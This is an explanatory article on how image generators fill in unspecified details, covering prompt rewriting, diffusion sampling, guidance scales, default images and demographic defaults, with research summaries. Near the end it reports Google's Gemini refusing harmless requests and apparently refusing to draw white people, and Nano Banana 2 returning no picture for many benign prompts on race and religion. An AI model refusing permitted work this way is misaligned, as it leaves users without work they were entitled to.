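# How image generators should respond to vague requests, graphic requests and requests with a missing picture

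## How an image generator turns a request into a picture

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description. Some people use one directly, such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. Others ask for a picture in ordinary language through a chat assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or xAI's Grok.

Many requests are underspecified, meaning that quite different pictures would satisfy them. "Draw a dog" specifies the animal but leaves open the breed, the pose, the background, and whether the result should look like a photograph or a cartoon. Other requests have a missing input because they refer to a picture, such as a photo to retouch, that the user never attached or that arrived blank. Others ask for graphic content, which developers define differently but which broadly covers realistic or detailed depictions of injury, death, cruelty or sexual acts. How a system can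 respond to any of these requests depends on which of its parts handles it.

### From the chat window to the image tool

In a chat assistant, a request such as "draw a dog" goes first to the language model that answers questions in the conversation. OpenAI's current developer guide describes image generation as a tool that this model can call. The model decides when and how to call it, though developers can use a setting to force the call. xAI's *Image Generation Tool* guide describes a similar arrangement for Grok, which decides whether to call the tool, writes the text for the image model, chooses the picture's proportions and returns the picture with a written reply.

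The chat model therefore writes the prompt (the text the generator works from), which may differ from what the user typed. This step is called prompt rewriting. According to OpenAI's guide, the chat model revises prompts automatically, and developers can read the revised version afterwards. In the guide's example, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, which leaves it unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming. The amount of rewriting varies. The example in xAI's guide, a surfing corgi in the style of a Japanese woodblock print, comes through almost unchanged.

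Developers who already have the exact prompt they want can often bypass the chat model. xAI directs them to a separate image service, and OpenAI's *Image generation* guide recommends a direct route to anyone who needs a single picture from one prompt. Bypassing the chat model has not always avoided the rewriter. When Microsoft offered OpenAI's older DALL-E 3 model through its Azure cloud service, the rewriter ran on every request and customers could not turn it off. It could also rewrite the same prompt differently from run to run.

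OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safety checks that run before the generator makes a picture and another that examines the finished picture.

### The instructions behind prompt rewriting

*Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) includes the full instructions for the rewriter used with Lens, a fairly small text-to-image model. The team trained Lens on about 800 million pictures with captions written by another model, which average 109 words. When the team trained three small test models that differed only in their captions, the one with detailed captions did better than the ones with brief captions or a mixture. But a model trained on such long captions has little to work from when the request is only "a dog". The team therefore uses a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to rewrite short requests into prompts that resemble the training captions.

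Under its instructions, the rewriter must produce exactly one description of one scene. It may add "reasonable visual details" that make the picture concrete and coherent, as long as they fit the user's description and don't introduce important new objects. It must not change anything the user specified. It must also avoid words such as "maybe" and "or", and it must not offer several options or ask questions.

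Worked examples follow the rules, and they give a better idea than the rules do of how much the rewriter settles.

| Request | Some of what the example rewrite adds |
|---|---|
| A surfer | a large wave, bright tropical sunlight, a turquoise ocean, the look of sports photography |
| A bathroom | modern fittings, a freestanding white bathtub, large stone tiles, a small plant |
| A woman standing on a street | she is young and alone, with long dark hair and a beige trench coat, just after sunrise |
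| A family portrait | a father, a mother, a teenage daughter and a young son in a sunlit garden |

The family portrait arguably breaks the rule against adding important new objects, since the request didn't mention children or say how many people to show. But a picture of a family has to contain some number of people, so if the rewriter had left the number out of the prompt, it would have been left to the generator.

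Other developers build on the same assumption. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, write that the rewriter in their system, developed at ByteDance, must infer plausible details that the user left out while keeping to the explicit request. When they lengthened ordinary prose prompts, all five publicly available models they tested ended up producing worse pictures than they had from the shortest prompts. Quality kept rising only when the added text carried more information about the picture, which in their system means named fields for objects, positions and relations. A rewriter therefore seems to help by making decisions about the picture rather than by adding adjectives. But a model judged these pictures, over 150 prompts, so the result does not show whether users would have made the same decisions.

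Users can make more of the decisions themselves by giving more detail than "Draw a dog", which specifies only the subject. OpenAI's *Creating images with ChatGPT* (2026) advises that one to three clear sentences are usually enough, and that they should cover the picture's purpose, subject, action, setting and style.

### Sampling a picture

Suppose the generator receives only the prompt "a dog". Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains the method plainly.

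Training starts from pictures with captions. The training program adds random noise to a picture, a little at a time over perhaps a thousand steps, until only static remains. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the program runs the process backwards:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers.
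2. The program fills a canvas with fresh random noise. For a color picture 1,024 pixels square, that is about 3.1 million random numbers, though many systems save effort by working on a compressed version.
3. The network predicts the noise in the current canvas, given the prompt, and the program removes a little of it.
4. The program repeats step 3 a fixed number of times and outputs what is left.

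The generator samples a picture from a conditional distribution, p(image | text), which gives the probability of each possible image given the text. The same prompt with different starting noise produces a different picture.

This helps to explain where the breed of the dog comes from. By the ordinary rules of probability,

p(image | "a dog") = sum over breeds of p(breed | "a dog") × p(image | breed, "a dog").

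When a request says only "a dog", the breed comes from random sampling rather than an explicit rule, and the odds depend on the pictures paired with similar captions in training. What a model tends to draw for a feature that the request leaves open is its default. If a language model first rewrites "a dog" as "a golden retriever on a lawn", it chooses the breed and setting itself, and its defaults then matter more than the image model's.

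This process also explains why a generator always returns an image. The encoder converts any text into numbers, even if it is misspelled, in a language that was rare in the training data, or empty. For any input, the probabilities of all possible images add up to one, with no share reserved for "no picture". The loop then runs its fixed number of steps and stops, and a diffusion model on its own has no way to signal that it couldn't interpret the prompt. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models produce an output by design even when the prompt contains unknown terms, and that some then return near-identical "default images" for unrelated requests.

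### Guidance and the empty prompt

Plain sampling tends to give pictures that match the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Their models worked from category labels, such as a breed of dog, and not from captions. During training they deleted the label from some examples at random, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with a label and without one. Text-to-image models apply the same method to captions. Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, put the usual share of such deletions at 5 to 20 percent. At each step of generation the program then runs the network twice, once with the prompt (the conditional prediction) and once with an empty prompt (the unconditional prediction), and combines the two:

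prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

The number w, the guidance scale, controls how strongly the text steers the picture away from what the model would draw with no text.

At w = 0 the second term vanishes, and the user's words have no effect. At w = 1 the two unconditional terms cancel and only the conditional prediction remains. *CFG-Zero* (2025) describes this setting as no guidance. (Ho and Salimans wrote the formula slightly differently, so their 0 corresponds to 1 here.) Above 1, the program overshoots the conditional prediction. If the unconditional prediction for some pixel is 2 and the conditional prediction is 3, then w = 5 gives 2 + 5 × 1 = 7, well above both predictions. Lens uses 5.0 by default, with 20 steps, while a faster version takes four steps and uses no guidance.

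In an idealized reading, guidance amounts to sampling from a distribution proportional to p(image) × p(text | image)^w, where w is the guidance scale and the second factor measures how well the text fits the image. As an invented example, suppose the training data held only two kinds of picture, in equal numbers: close-up portraits of dogs, which the caption "a dog" fits with probability 0.9, and landscapes with a dog somewhere in them, which it fits with probability 0.5. At w = 1 the model would draw a portrait about 64 percent of the time. At w = 5 it would do so about 95 percent of the time, because 0.9 to the fifth power is about nineteen times 0.5 to the fifth power. Ho and Salimans stress that real networks do not follow the idealized formula exactly, but the effect runs in the same direction: a high guidance scale makes a portrait much more likely, even though the user never asked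 for one.

Stronger guidance therefore makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. According to Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, it can also change who appears in pictures of people. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that large values of w produce over-saturated colors. Most of the automatic scores that researchers use to compare generators are nevertheless higher for pictures made with a large w, so developers who tune their models by these scores have a reason to set it high.

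If the prompt is empty, the conditional and unconditional predictions are the same, so their difference is zero and w has no effect. The model draws from p(image), its overall distribution of pictures. When Phunyaphibarn and colleagues ran models with no text or other input, the base version of Stable Diffusion produced plausible pictures, but several models adapted from it for narrower jobs, such as editing a photo on instruction, produced poor ones with little recognizable content. Poor unconditional predictions affect ordinary requests too, because the formula uses them at every step. Using the base model's unconditional prediction instead improved the adapted models' normal output.

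### Generators that work token by token

Some generators build a picture in the way that a language model builds a sentence. They represent the picture as a sequence of visual tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and predict the next token from the prompt and the tokens so far. There is no static to clean up. Researchers call these models autoregressive, and one attraction is that a single network can handle both words and pictures. (OpenAI moved in the direction of a single model in 2025: OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) presented image generation as native to the chat model GPT-4o, which could draw on the text and pictures already in the conversation.)

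Token-by-token models also sample from p(image | text), and most of them rely heavily on guidance. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models with guidance switched off and the likeliest token chosen every time. A request for a glass bowl of oranges on a table produced a nearly uniform patch of color. Large parts of most photographs are plain, so repeating the previous token is usually a good guess, with or without a prompt. Because the conditional and unconditional predictions both favor repetition, subtracting one from the other largely removes this bias and leaves the detail specific to the prompt.

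### Five possible responses

A generator of either type can do one thing with "draw a dog", which is to draw. Any other response has to come from the parts around it, the chat model or the safety checks, and a developer can close off some of those responses. The published Lens rewriter may not ask questions and must always output a prompt, so unless somebody puts a chat model in front of it, no user of Lens will ever hear "which breed?". A full system has five responses open to it, whatever the request:

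1. Draw the picture, and fill in whatever the request left open.
2. Ask a clarifying question before drawing, to settle something such as the breed or the style.
3. Point out a problem, for instance that the photo the user mentions never arrived.
4. Refuse, which means declining before any picture exists. A system can also make a picture, check it and withhold it, and the user again ends up without one.
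5. Draw something milder than the user asked for, which the rules allow.

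## What a model draws when the request is vague

Like "draw a dog", the request "draw a wedding cake" leaves much of the picture open, including the number of tiers, the color of the icing and the table under the cake, but people usually don't mind.

### Underspecified, ambiguous and unfamiliar requests

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, brought the idea of underspecification from linguistics to image generators. Their paper argues a position and reports no experiments. They point out that any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture shows, and they sort the omissions by kind:

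- **Things nobody bothers to mention.** People in pictures normally wear clothes, and light comes from somewhere.
- **Local facts.** "A man counting money in a car" doesn't say which country's banknotes to draw, or which side the steering wheel is on.
- **Implied objects.** A monkey cutting a cake needs something to cut it with.
- **The picture itself.** It could be a photograph or a woodcut, seen from above or from the ground, with the subject facing any direction.

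Ambiguity is a different problem. In "The man picked up the bat", the bat could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Sentence structure can cause the same trouble: if a cat chases a mouse on a skateboard, either animal could be riding. The user nearly always has one meaning in mind, and a picture of the other meaning is simply wrong. A white wedding cake and a chocolate one, by contrast, are both correct answers to the same request. (Hutchinson and colleagues sometimes use "underspecification" loosely enough to cover both problems, but they list the cases separately.)

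A clear request can also fail because the model never learned a word in it. "Hevonen," the Finnish word for horse, is as clear to a Finn as "horse" is to an English speaker. If the model hasn't learned it, adding the horse's color to the request would not convey that the user wants a horse.

### Is a default a hallucination?

Researchers who study language models use "hallucination" for content that comes from a model's prior knowledge or biases rather than its input. In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) extend the term to images. If a prompt names an object without giving its attributes, and the picture shows an attribute the prompt does not imply, they call this an attribute hallucination. For example, "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" may always produce a tall, white, tiered one.

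Their short paper has no experiments either, but it points out a gap in how image generators are tested. Most tests check whether the picture contains what the user asked for, so a generator could pass every one of them and still draw the same cake for every user who asks for one.

Taken literally, though, the definition makes every picture of a wedding cake a hallucination. Icing has to be some color, and the words "a wedding cake" don't imply white or chocolate. If every possible picture counts as a hallucination, counting hallucinations can't distinguish a good generator from a bad one.

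A model could respond to a vague request by drawing a vague picture. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest blurring the background, drawing stick figures, or turning a person away from the viewer to hide the face. These techniques work for only some features, since a doctor seen from behind still has hair, a height and clothes. The picture may also be less useful, as a stick figure might be to a user who wanted an illustration for a leaflet. Hutchinson and colleagues expect that returning several pictures that differ in whatever the request left open will be more practical in most applications.

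That second strategy also suggests a better reading of the definition, as a description of a set of pictures rather than a single one. Kasaei and Rohban's examples depend on the words "consistently" and "always", which only make sense for a set. One white cake is not evidence that a model favors white cakes, but ten in a row are, because a model that drew them half the time would produce such a run only about once in a thousand tries. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) likewise measures stereotyping in pictures of people by counting how often a neutral prompt produces the stereotype.

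The word "hallucination" fits better when the model adds something it could have left out. Kasaei and Rohban also describe object hallucinations, such as oranges in a bowl of apples, and relation hallucinations, such as a leash between "a man and a dog". The model could have drawn the apples without oranges. It had to place the man and the dog somewhere in relation to each other, but it didn't have to draw a leash.

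Chen and colleagues, whose rewriter turns short prompts into detailed plans, use a different test for hallucination. They had a language model audit the reasoning behind the plans they used as training examples, and told it that imagined detail is "wanted" and that the fault lies in asserting a specific detail without giving a reason. By that standard, one of two identical white cakes could be acceptable and the other a hallucination, depending on the reasoning that came before each. This is a sensible rule for training a rewriter, but it can't be applied to a finished picture. For the doctor's coat and the tiers of the cake, "default" is the more accurate word, since it describes a tendency and doesn't imply that a neutral picture was available.

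### Where the missing details come from

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of a diffusion model determines features that the prompt doesn't mention. The relevant layers are cross-attention layers, which bring in information from the prompt, and self-attention layers, which relate the parts of the picture to one another.

The researchers generated pictures from open prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a separate program to label what each picture showed. They then trained simple classifiers to predict those labels from the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it runs. The classifiers did better with activations taken just after self-attention layers than just after cross-attention layers.

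They attribute the choice to the random starting noise, since the prompt contains no word for the missing feature. The noise may happen to suggest a certain hairstyle in one area and lipstick in another. Self-attention spreads these hints across the image until they form one coherent person.

A classifier can pick up information that the network never uses, so Zaleska and colleagues also altered the activations to see whether the pictures changed. They tried to even out the mix of men and women in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures. The unaltered model scored 0.564, where 0 is a perfect match to the target mix. Altering activations after cross-attention layers lowered the score to 0.365, while altering them after self-attention layers lowered it to 0.085. When the researchers retrained the layers instead, retraining self-attention worked better for gender but worse for age and race. The case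 for self-attention is therefore fairly strong, though not conclusive.

When a request is vague, a model's training determines which person it is likely to draw, just as it determines which breed of dog. When asked for "a photo of the USA president", the larger model SDXL typically draws Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden.

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, found that many of these choices can be read from the model's activations long before the picture itself is readable. They trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through generation. The training set held about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 pictures, and many of the questions concerned details that the prompt had left open. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question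 was what color the letter would be, and the answer was dark green.

At step 6 of 28, when the image is still a blur, the trained reader used the activations to answer 66.6 percent of the questions about unstated details correctly. A vision model of similar size, given a preview of the picture decoded at the same step, answered 43.5 percent correctly. The reader got 35.9 percent right by guessing without any activations, so the activations added about 31 percentage points.

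Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while accuracy on colors, textures, clothing and hair rose much more in later steps. The model may settle composition first and color afterwards, but Yamamoto and colleagues note that a low early score could mean either that the information doesn't exist yet or that their reader can't extract it.

They also tested whether the reader had learned something real about the generator. They adjusted the generator until the reader's output for the medium, from early activations, was "pencil" instead of "photography", and did the same for seven other attributes. When they allowed only small changes to the picture, the finished images showed the intended attribute 41 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when they used the vision model instead of the reader. The experiments used only one generator, and language models did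 all the grading.

### When the default wins over the request

Defaults can also displace things that the user specified. In *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) studied prompts that video generators get wrong. One prompt asks for a tall sandcastle on a beach, which is then flattened by a wave. The beach and sandcastle in the video look good, but the sandcastle is still standing in the last frame. Kang and Zwicker argue that such a failure is a good video of an easier prompt, which they call the default prompt. It is the original prompt with its difficult part removed or relaxed.

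They tested three kinds of difficulty on a model called Mochi, and then tried the usual remedy, stronger guidance.

| What the user asks for | What the video shows instead | Failure rate | Failure rate with stronger guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual combination: a snowy beach with waves | A tropical beach with waves | 47.2% | 29.7% |
| An absence: a highway at sunset with no vehicles | A highway at sunset | 36.5% | 40.7% |
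| A late event: a wave flattens a sandcastle | A sandcastle on a beach | 49.5% | 52.7% |

The test prompts were all designed to cause trouble, so ordinary requests should fail less often.

To check their account, Kang and Zwicker generated eight videos for each kind of difficulty, one per category, directly from the default prompts. A model then judged whether each video matched the failure. All eight matched for late events, six for unusual combinations and four for absences, though they consider the absence check uninformative because an empty highway can turn up by luck. Eight videos per kind of difficulty is a small amount of evidence for a broad claim.

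Their second line of evidence is a number they call demand. At each of the early steps, they run the network on the same noisy canvas with the full prompt, with the default prompt and with no text, and compute

demand = ‖full − default‖ / ‖full − no text‖,

where each term is the network's prediction and the bars measure the size of the difference. They then average over the steps. If demand is close to 0, adding the wave to the prompt hardly changes the prediction. If it is close to 1, the wave changes the prediction about as much as the whole prompt does.

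For unusual combinations and late events, the prompts that failed tended to have lower demand than those that succeeded, but for absences they tended to have higher demand. In the failed cases, the words "no vehicles" had a large effect on the prediction but vehicles still appeared, which suggests that mentioning vehicles pushed the video toward them. The correlations are weak, but they have the same sign on all three models that Kang and Zwicker tested.

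This would explain the table. Stronger guidance can amplify a faint signal for snow until snow appears, but it can't reverse a push toward vehicles. It also can't delay the wave until the end, because it applies equally to every frame. The results for stronger guidance come from Mochi, and one of the other models responded differently.

### Words the model does not recognize

If the model can't interpret any of the prompt, it may have no easier version of the request to draw. Simonen and colleagues investigated what Midjourney draws in such cases. They began with words that have more than one meaning, and with prompts such as e-mail addresses, but these produced too few default images to study. They had more success with 130 prompts from six other categories.

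| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Rare or invented names | Kirk Kirkson |
| Corrupted words | tractoajrte |
| Web addresses | www.quora.com |
| Words from languages with little training data (Finnish and Tagalog) | gubat (Tagalog for forest) |
| Glitch tokens, which are strings known to cause odd behavior in language models | rawdownload |
| Syllables and abbreviations | BCD |

Each prompt produced four pictures. Two of the researchers sorted the 520 results by eye and found ten images that recurred for unrelated prompts. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

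The researchers used the same starting noise for every prompt. When they changed the noise but kept the prompt, they got a different default image with some of the same motifs. Adding a style such as cubism changed the look but kept the motif. In longer prompts, the words that Midjourney did recognize determined the image, and the default images disappeared.

Simonen and colleagues explain this by comparing the model's internal space to a landscape. Familiar concepts are hills that attract attention, and the plains between them correspond to nothing in particular. A prompt without a strong association leaves the model on a plain, where it produces generic patterns. The association could be weak because the term was missing from the training data, or because the term is common but doesn't bring any particular picture to mind. The second possibility matters because their prompts include "www.facebook.com"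 and "YMCA", which are well known.

A word that gives the model almost no information acts much like an empty prompt, so the starting noise largely determines the picture. Unrelated prompts of this kind would then give the same picture from the same noise and a different picture from new noise, which is what the researchers saw. This explanation is an inference, because they had no access to Midjourney's model or training data and could not rule out that hidden prompt rewriting plays a part.

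To find out whether default images occur in ordinary use, the researchers collected prompts and pictures from Midjourney's public chat channels between July 2022 and March 2025. They kept prompts of up to 25 characters, which left 189,432 prompts and 757,728 pictures. A program grouped pictures that looked alike, then discarded any group whose prompts shared a common word or were close in meaning, since "dog" and "labrador" ought to produce similar pictures. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, just under 5 percent of the total. That figure is not an estimate of how common default images are on Midjourney, because the sample contained only short prompts and the result depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. None of the ten images from the first experiment appeared, probably because ordinary users get new random noise each time.

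Users don't always notice a default. In an online study, 48 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked four pictures, given the prompt. The researchers had secretly altered some prompts before generating the pictures.

| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Matches the prompt | 4.6 |
| An invented word replaced "raven" | 4.9 |
| An invented word replaced "leaves and flowers" | 2.6 |
| A default image | 2.4 |

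In the second picture, something on the woman's head could pass for a raven, and people rated this picture slightly above the one that had followed its prompt exactly. The study used only one picture per condition, so its results don't show how often this happens. They do show that user satisfaction is poor evidence that a model understood the request.

The default images were mostly pretty and rather empty. They showed portraits, usually of women, along with birds, flowers, clouds, floating islands and endless staircases. Simonen and colleagues call some of them uncanny and compare some pictures from Midjourney's version 5 to surrealism and the paintings of Hieronymus Bosch, but they describe none as violent or gory. Midjourney's moderation may have kept some prompts out of the sample, but a nonsense word contains little that a moderation filter would block.

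### What remains after a hundred rounds

Another way to expose a model's defaults is to have it repeatedly redraw its own pictures from descriptions of them. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected the image generator SDXL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. SDXL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers ran each of 100 starting prompts at seven levels of randomness in the descriptions, for 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

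The starting prompts were specific. The researchers chose them to be as different from one another as possible, and many were elaborate, such as a scene of eight weary travelers setting out at sunrise. The vagueness came from the descriptions, because 50 words can't cover everything in a picture. The generator had to fill in whatever the description left out.

An invented example shows how the original request can stop affecting the image. Suppose the description omits the weather one time in five, and that SDXL draws a storm four times in five when the weather isn't mentioned. A sunny scene then has a 16 percent chance of turning stormy in the first round. After ten rounds the chance of a storm is about 71 percent, and it eventually levels off at 80 percent, SDXL's default rate, whether the run began with sunshine or rain.

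The real loops behaved much like this. The descriptions moved quickly away from the starting prompts, and the size of the change between rounds stabilized after about 20 rounds. When the researchers sorted all 700 final descriptions by similarity, they found 12 groups, including lighthouses in storms, gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms, city streets at night, rustic buildings, villages, and food on a table. They call the result "visual elevator music". More randomness in the descriptions made individual steps larger, but the loops still ended with much the same scenes.

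The number 12 deserves less weight than the pattern. The sorting method always divides its material into groups, and it mostly produced 15 to 20 groups when the researchers applied it to each level of randomness separately. Some of the groups are very broad, such as "sports and action imagery".

Hintze and colleagues attribute the convergence to the training data, which may contain many stock photos and tourist pictures. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze largely blames "a bias in the dataset", since the common denominator of the training pictures is "what we take pictures of". This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A test would require training models on different collections and comparing where their loops end up, which the paper proposes as future work.

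Part of the effect also comes from the describing model. In another experiment with four generators and four describers, the choice of describer accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the text changed per round, compared with 0.2 percent for the choice of generator. The main experiment also instructed the describer to write "in vivid, artistic terms", which may itself have made stormy lighthouses more likely than parking lots.

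The models in these loops did not train on anything during the study, so the drift shows tendencies they already had. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) nonetheless introduces the study as a clue to what will happen once AI systems train on their own output.

Those preferences were for decorative scenes, even when the starting subject was not decorative. One run began with a prime minister trying to win support for a fragile peace deal as military action loomed. The early pictures showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later ones showed people reading in a library, which became grander, and the run ended with a luxurious room with a red color scheme.

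## Defaults that developers choose for pictures of people

A request for "a nurse" doesn't specify the nurse's sex, age or race, so the system uses its defaults. A model learns some defaults from its training pictures. It may usually draw nurses as women, for example, because most of the nurses in those pictures were women. Developers choose other defaults by deciding what mix of people the pictures should show and changing the system to produce it.

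In early trials of OpenAI's DALL-E 3, most of the people it drew were white, young and female. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT, which rewrote users' requests for the image model, to describe a wider range of people. OpenAI wrote that it had "consciously chosen" to show more diverse groups when a request left their makeup open. The change affected the text sent to the image model but not the model's own tendencies.

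Prompt rewriting can also create a default that nobody chose. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) documents the built-in instructions that several image generators use to process requests. The instructions for Flux.2 concern objects and how they relate, but expanding a short request can still add details about people. One expanded prompt describes an aide as "a professional woman in her late 40s".

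Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a system's default was chosen or learned. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures with four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women at least 86 percent of the time for every prompt. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew women in 0.8 percent of pictures of "a human being" and 72.5 percent of pictures of "someone". A developer is unlikely to have chosen such a large difference between near-synonyms, so this default was probably learned.

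A face-analysis program classified about 96 percent of the people in both models' pictures as white. That label is rough, since Gemini's pictures showed a noticeably wider range of skin tones than OpenAI's.

### How strong the defaults are

Defaults would matter less if users could always override them by saying what they want. *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a test that researchers at the University of Melbourne published in September 2026, compares what a model draws by default with how well it follows requests that fit or contradict a stereotype.

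The researchers began with 5,737 pairs of sentences from two older collections of stereotypes. A language model turned these into 4,705 candidate triplets, each with three prompts for the same scene. In one triplet, the neutral prompt describes a mover helping with relocation, the stereotype prompt describes a man doing the job, and the anti-stereotype prompt describes a woman doing it.

They then selected the triplets for which a default seemed to exist:

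1. The image generator Qwen-Image drew three pictures for each prompt, or nine per triplet.
2. Two vision models scored each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype.
3. The researchers calculated a lean, |n − a| − |n − s|, where n, a and s are the scores of the neutral, anti-stereotype and stereotype pictures. A positive lean means that the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype picture.
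4. They kept the triplet if its average lean was positive according to either vision model.

For example, if the neutral picture scored 4, the stereotype picture 5 and the anti-stereotype picture 1, the lean would be 3 − 1 = 2, which counts toward keeping the triplet. This procedure kept 1,831 triplets, or 39 percent of the candidates.

A vision model measured the default by labeling each neutral picture with whichever of the two attributes it showed, or with "neither". The model was not told which attribute was the stereotype. It labeled 52 percent of Qwen-Image's pictures with the stereotype and 5 percent with the anti-stereotype. For a second model, which answered "neither" more often, the figures were 37 percent and 3.5 percent.

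The 52 percent figure comes from triplets that the researchers selected because Qwen-Image tended to produce the stereotype, so it does not mean that half of all vague requests produce one. The researchers also measured the default on the same pictures they had used for the selection, and some triplets will have qualified because three pictures happened to show the stereotype.

To check how much this mattered, they redrew 300 kept and 300 rejected triplets with new random noise. The share of kept triplets that leaned toward the stereotype fell from 87 percent to 61 percent, while 9 percent of the rejected ones now leaned that way. Weighting these results by the number of kept and rejected triplets suggests that about 29 percent of all candidates lean toward the stereotype. Even the candidates are not typical requests, because each one started as a recorded stereotype.

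The neutral prompts are also often not neutral. A language model checked those of 300 candidates and classified only 37 percent as having no cue for either side. Many of the contrasts have nothing to do with sex, age or race; one triplet, for example, is about whether a chess player looks smart or dumb.

The results for explicit requests are more informative. The researchers grouped the triplets by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype.

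| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Triplets | Success of stereotype requests | Success of anti-stereotype requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 38% | 39% |
| One or two | 398 | 81% | 53% |
| All three | 765 | 97% | 54% |

Where the default was strongest, 31 percent of the pictures meant to contradict a stereotype showed the stereotype instead. When the researchers asked for a woman mover, Qwen-Image drew a man every time.

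Both kinds of request succeeded about equally often where there was no default, which suggests that anti-stereotypes are no harder to draw. The gap remained with the new random noise, and it was larger on Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used in the selection. As the researchers point out, this is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the default causes the failures.

They also ran the neutral prompts on two commercial generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2 percent of these requests, so its average covers a different set of prompts. The last column shows scores for 297 triplets on which every generator returned at least one picture.

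| Generator | Neutral requests that produced a picture | Average stereotype score (0 to 5) | Score on the 297 shared triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7% | 3.49 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 3.39 | 3.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 100% | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 78.8% | 3.16 | 2.87 |

GPT Image 2 scored highest, even though the selection favored triplets on which Qwen-Image did poorly. GPT Image 2's pictures also matched the neutral prompt 99.6 percent of the time.

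Nano Banana 2 most often failed to return a picture when the subject was sensitive. It returned nothing for 44 percent of the prompts about race and 30 percent of those about religion. The examples the researchers list contain no slurs, sex or violence, and one only asks for a bartender being described after taking an order. But some barely describe a picture, such as "Bangladesh's social environment toward women". In the chat version, Nano Banana 2 answered race and religion prompts with text, which could be a sensible response to such a prompt.

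A developer who wants to replace a learned default has to know which feature to change. The researchers used a language model to rewrite the neutral prompts so that the pictures would be less stereotypical. For the mover, it added work clothes and left the person's sex open. When the researchers also specified which stereotype the prompt evoked, it added "regardless of gender". Qwen-Image scored 27.4 with the original prompts, 26.6 with the rewrites made without naming the stereotype and 36.0 with those made after naming it, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards pictures for matching the prompt and avoiding the stereotype. When a different vision model rescored a sample, the rewrites made after naming the stereotype again reduced stereotyping, but the combined score showed no clear improvement.

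### How OpenAI and Google changed their defaults

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 drew people. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. The company wanted the pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

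OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked. Its figure shows that users noticed more variety, but not how closely the mix of people matched the world's population or whether the pictures still fitted the rest of the prompt. With DALL-E 3, OpenAI found that early versions of its prompt rewriting sometimes caused this second problem by adding people to a scene or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human.

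Google's attempt failed publicly in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini app began making pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings among the pictures that caused outrage, along with Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Somebody who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures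 of people while it worked on a fix.

Raghavan did not explain what the tuning consisted of, but the condition OpenAI had used for DALL-E 2 shows how such an error can arise. "A soldier in 1943" specifies neither race nor gender, so a rule based only on whether a prompt specifies them would treat it like "firefighter". But the date and the soldier's uniform limit who the soldier could plausibly be.

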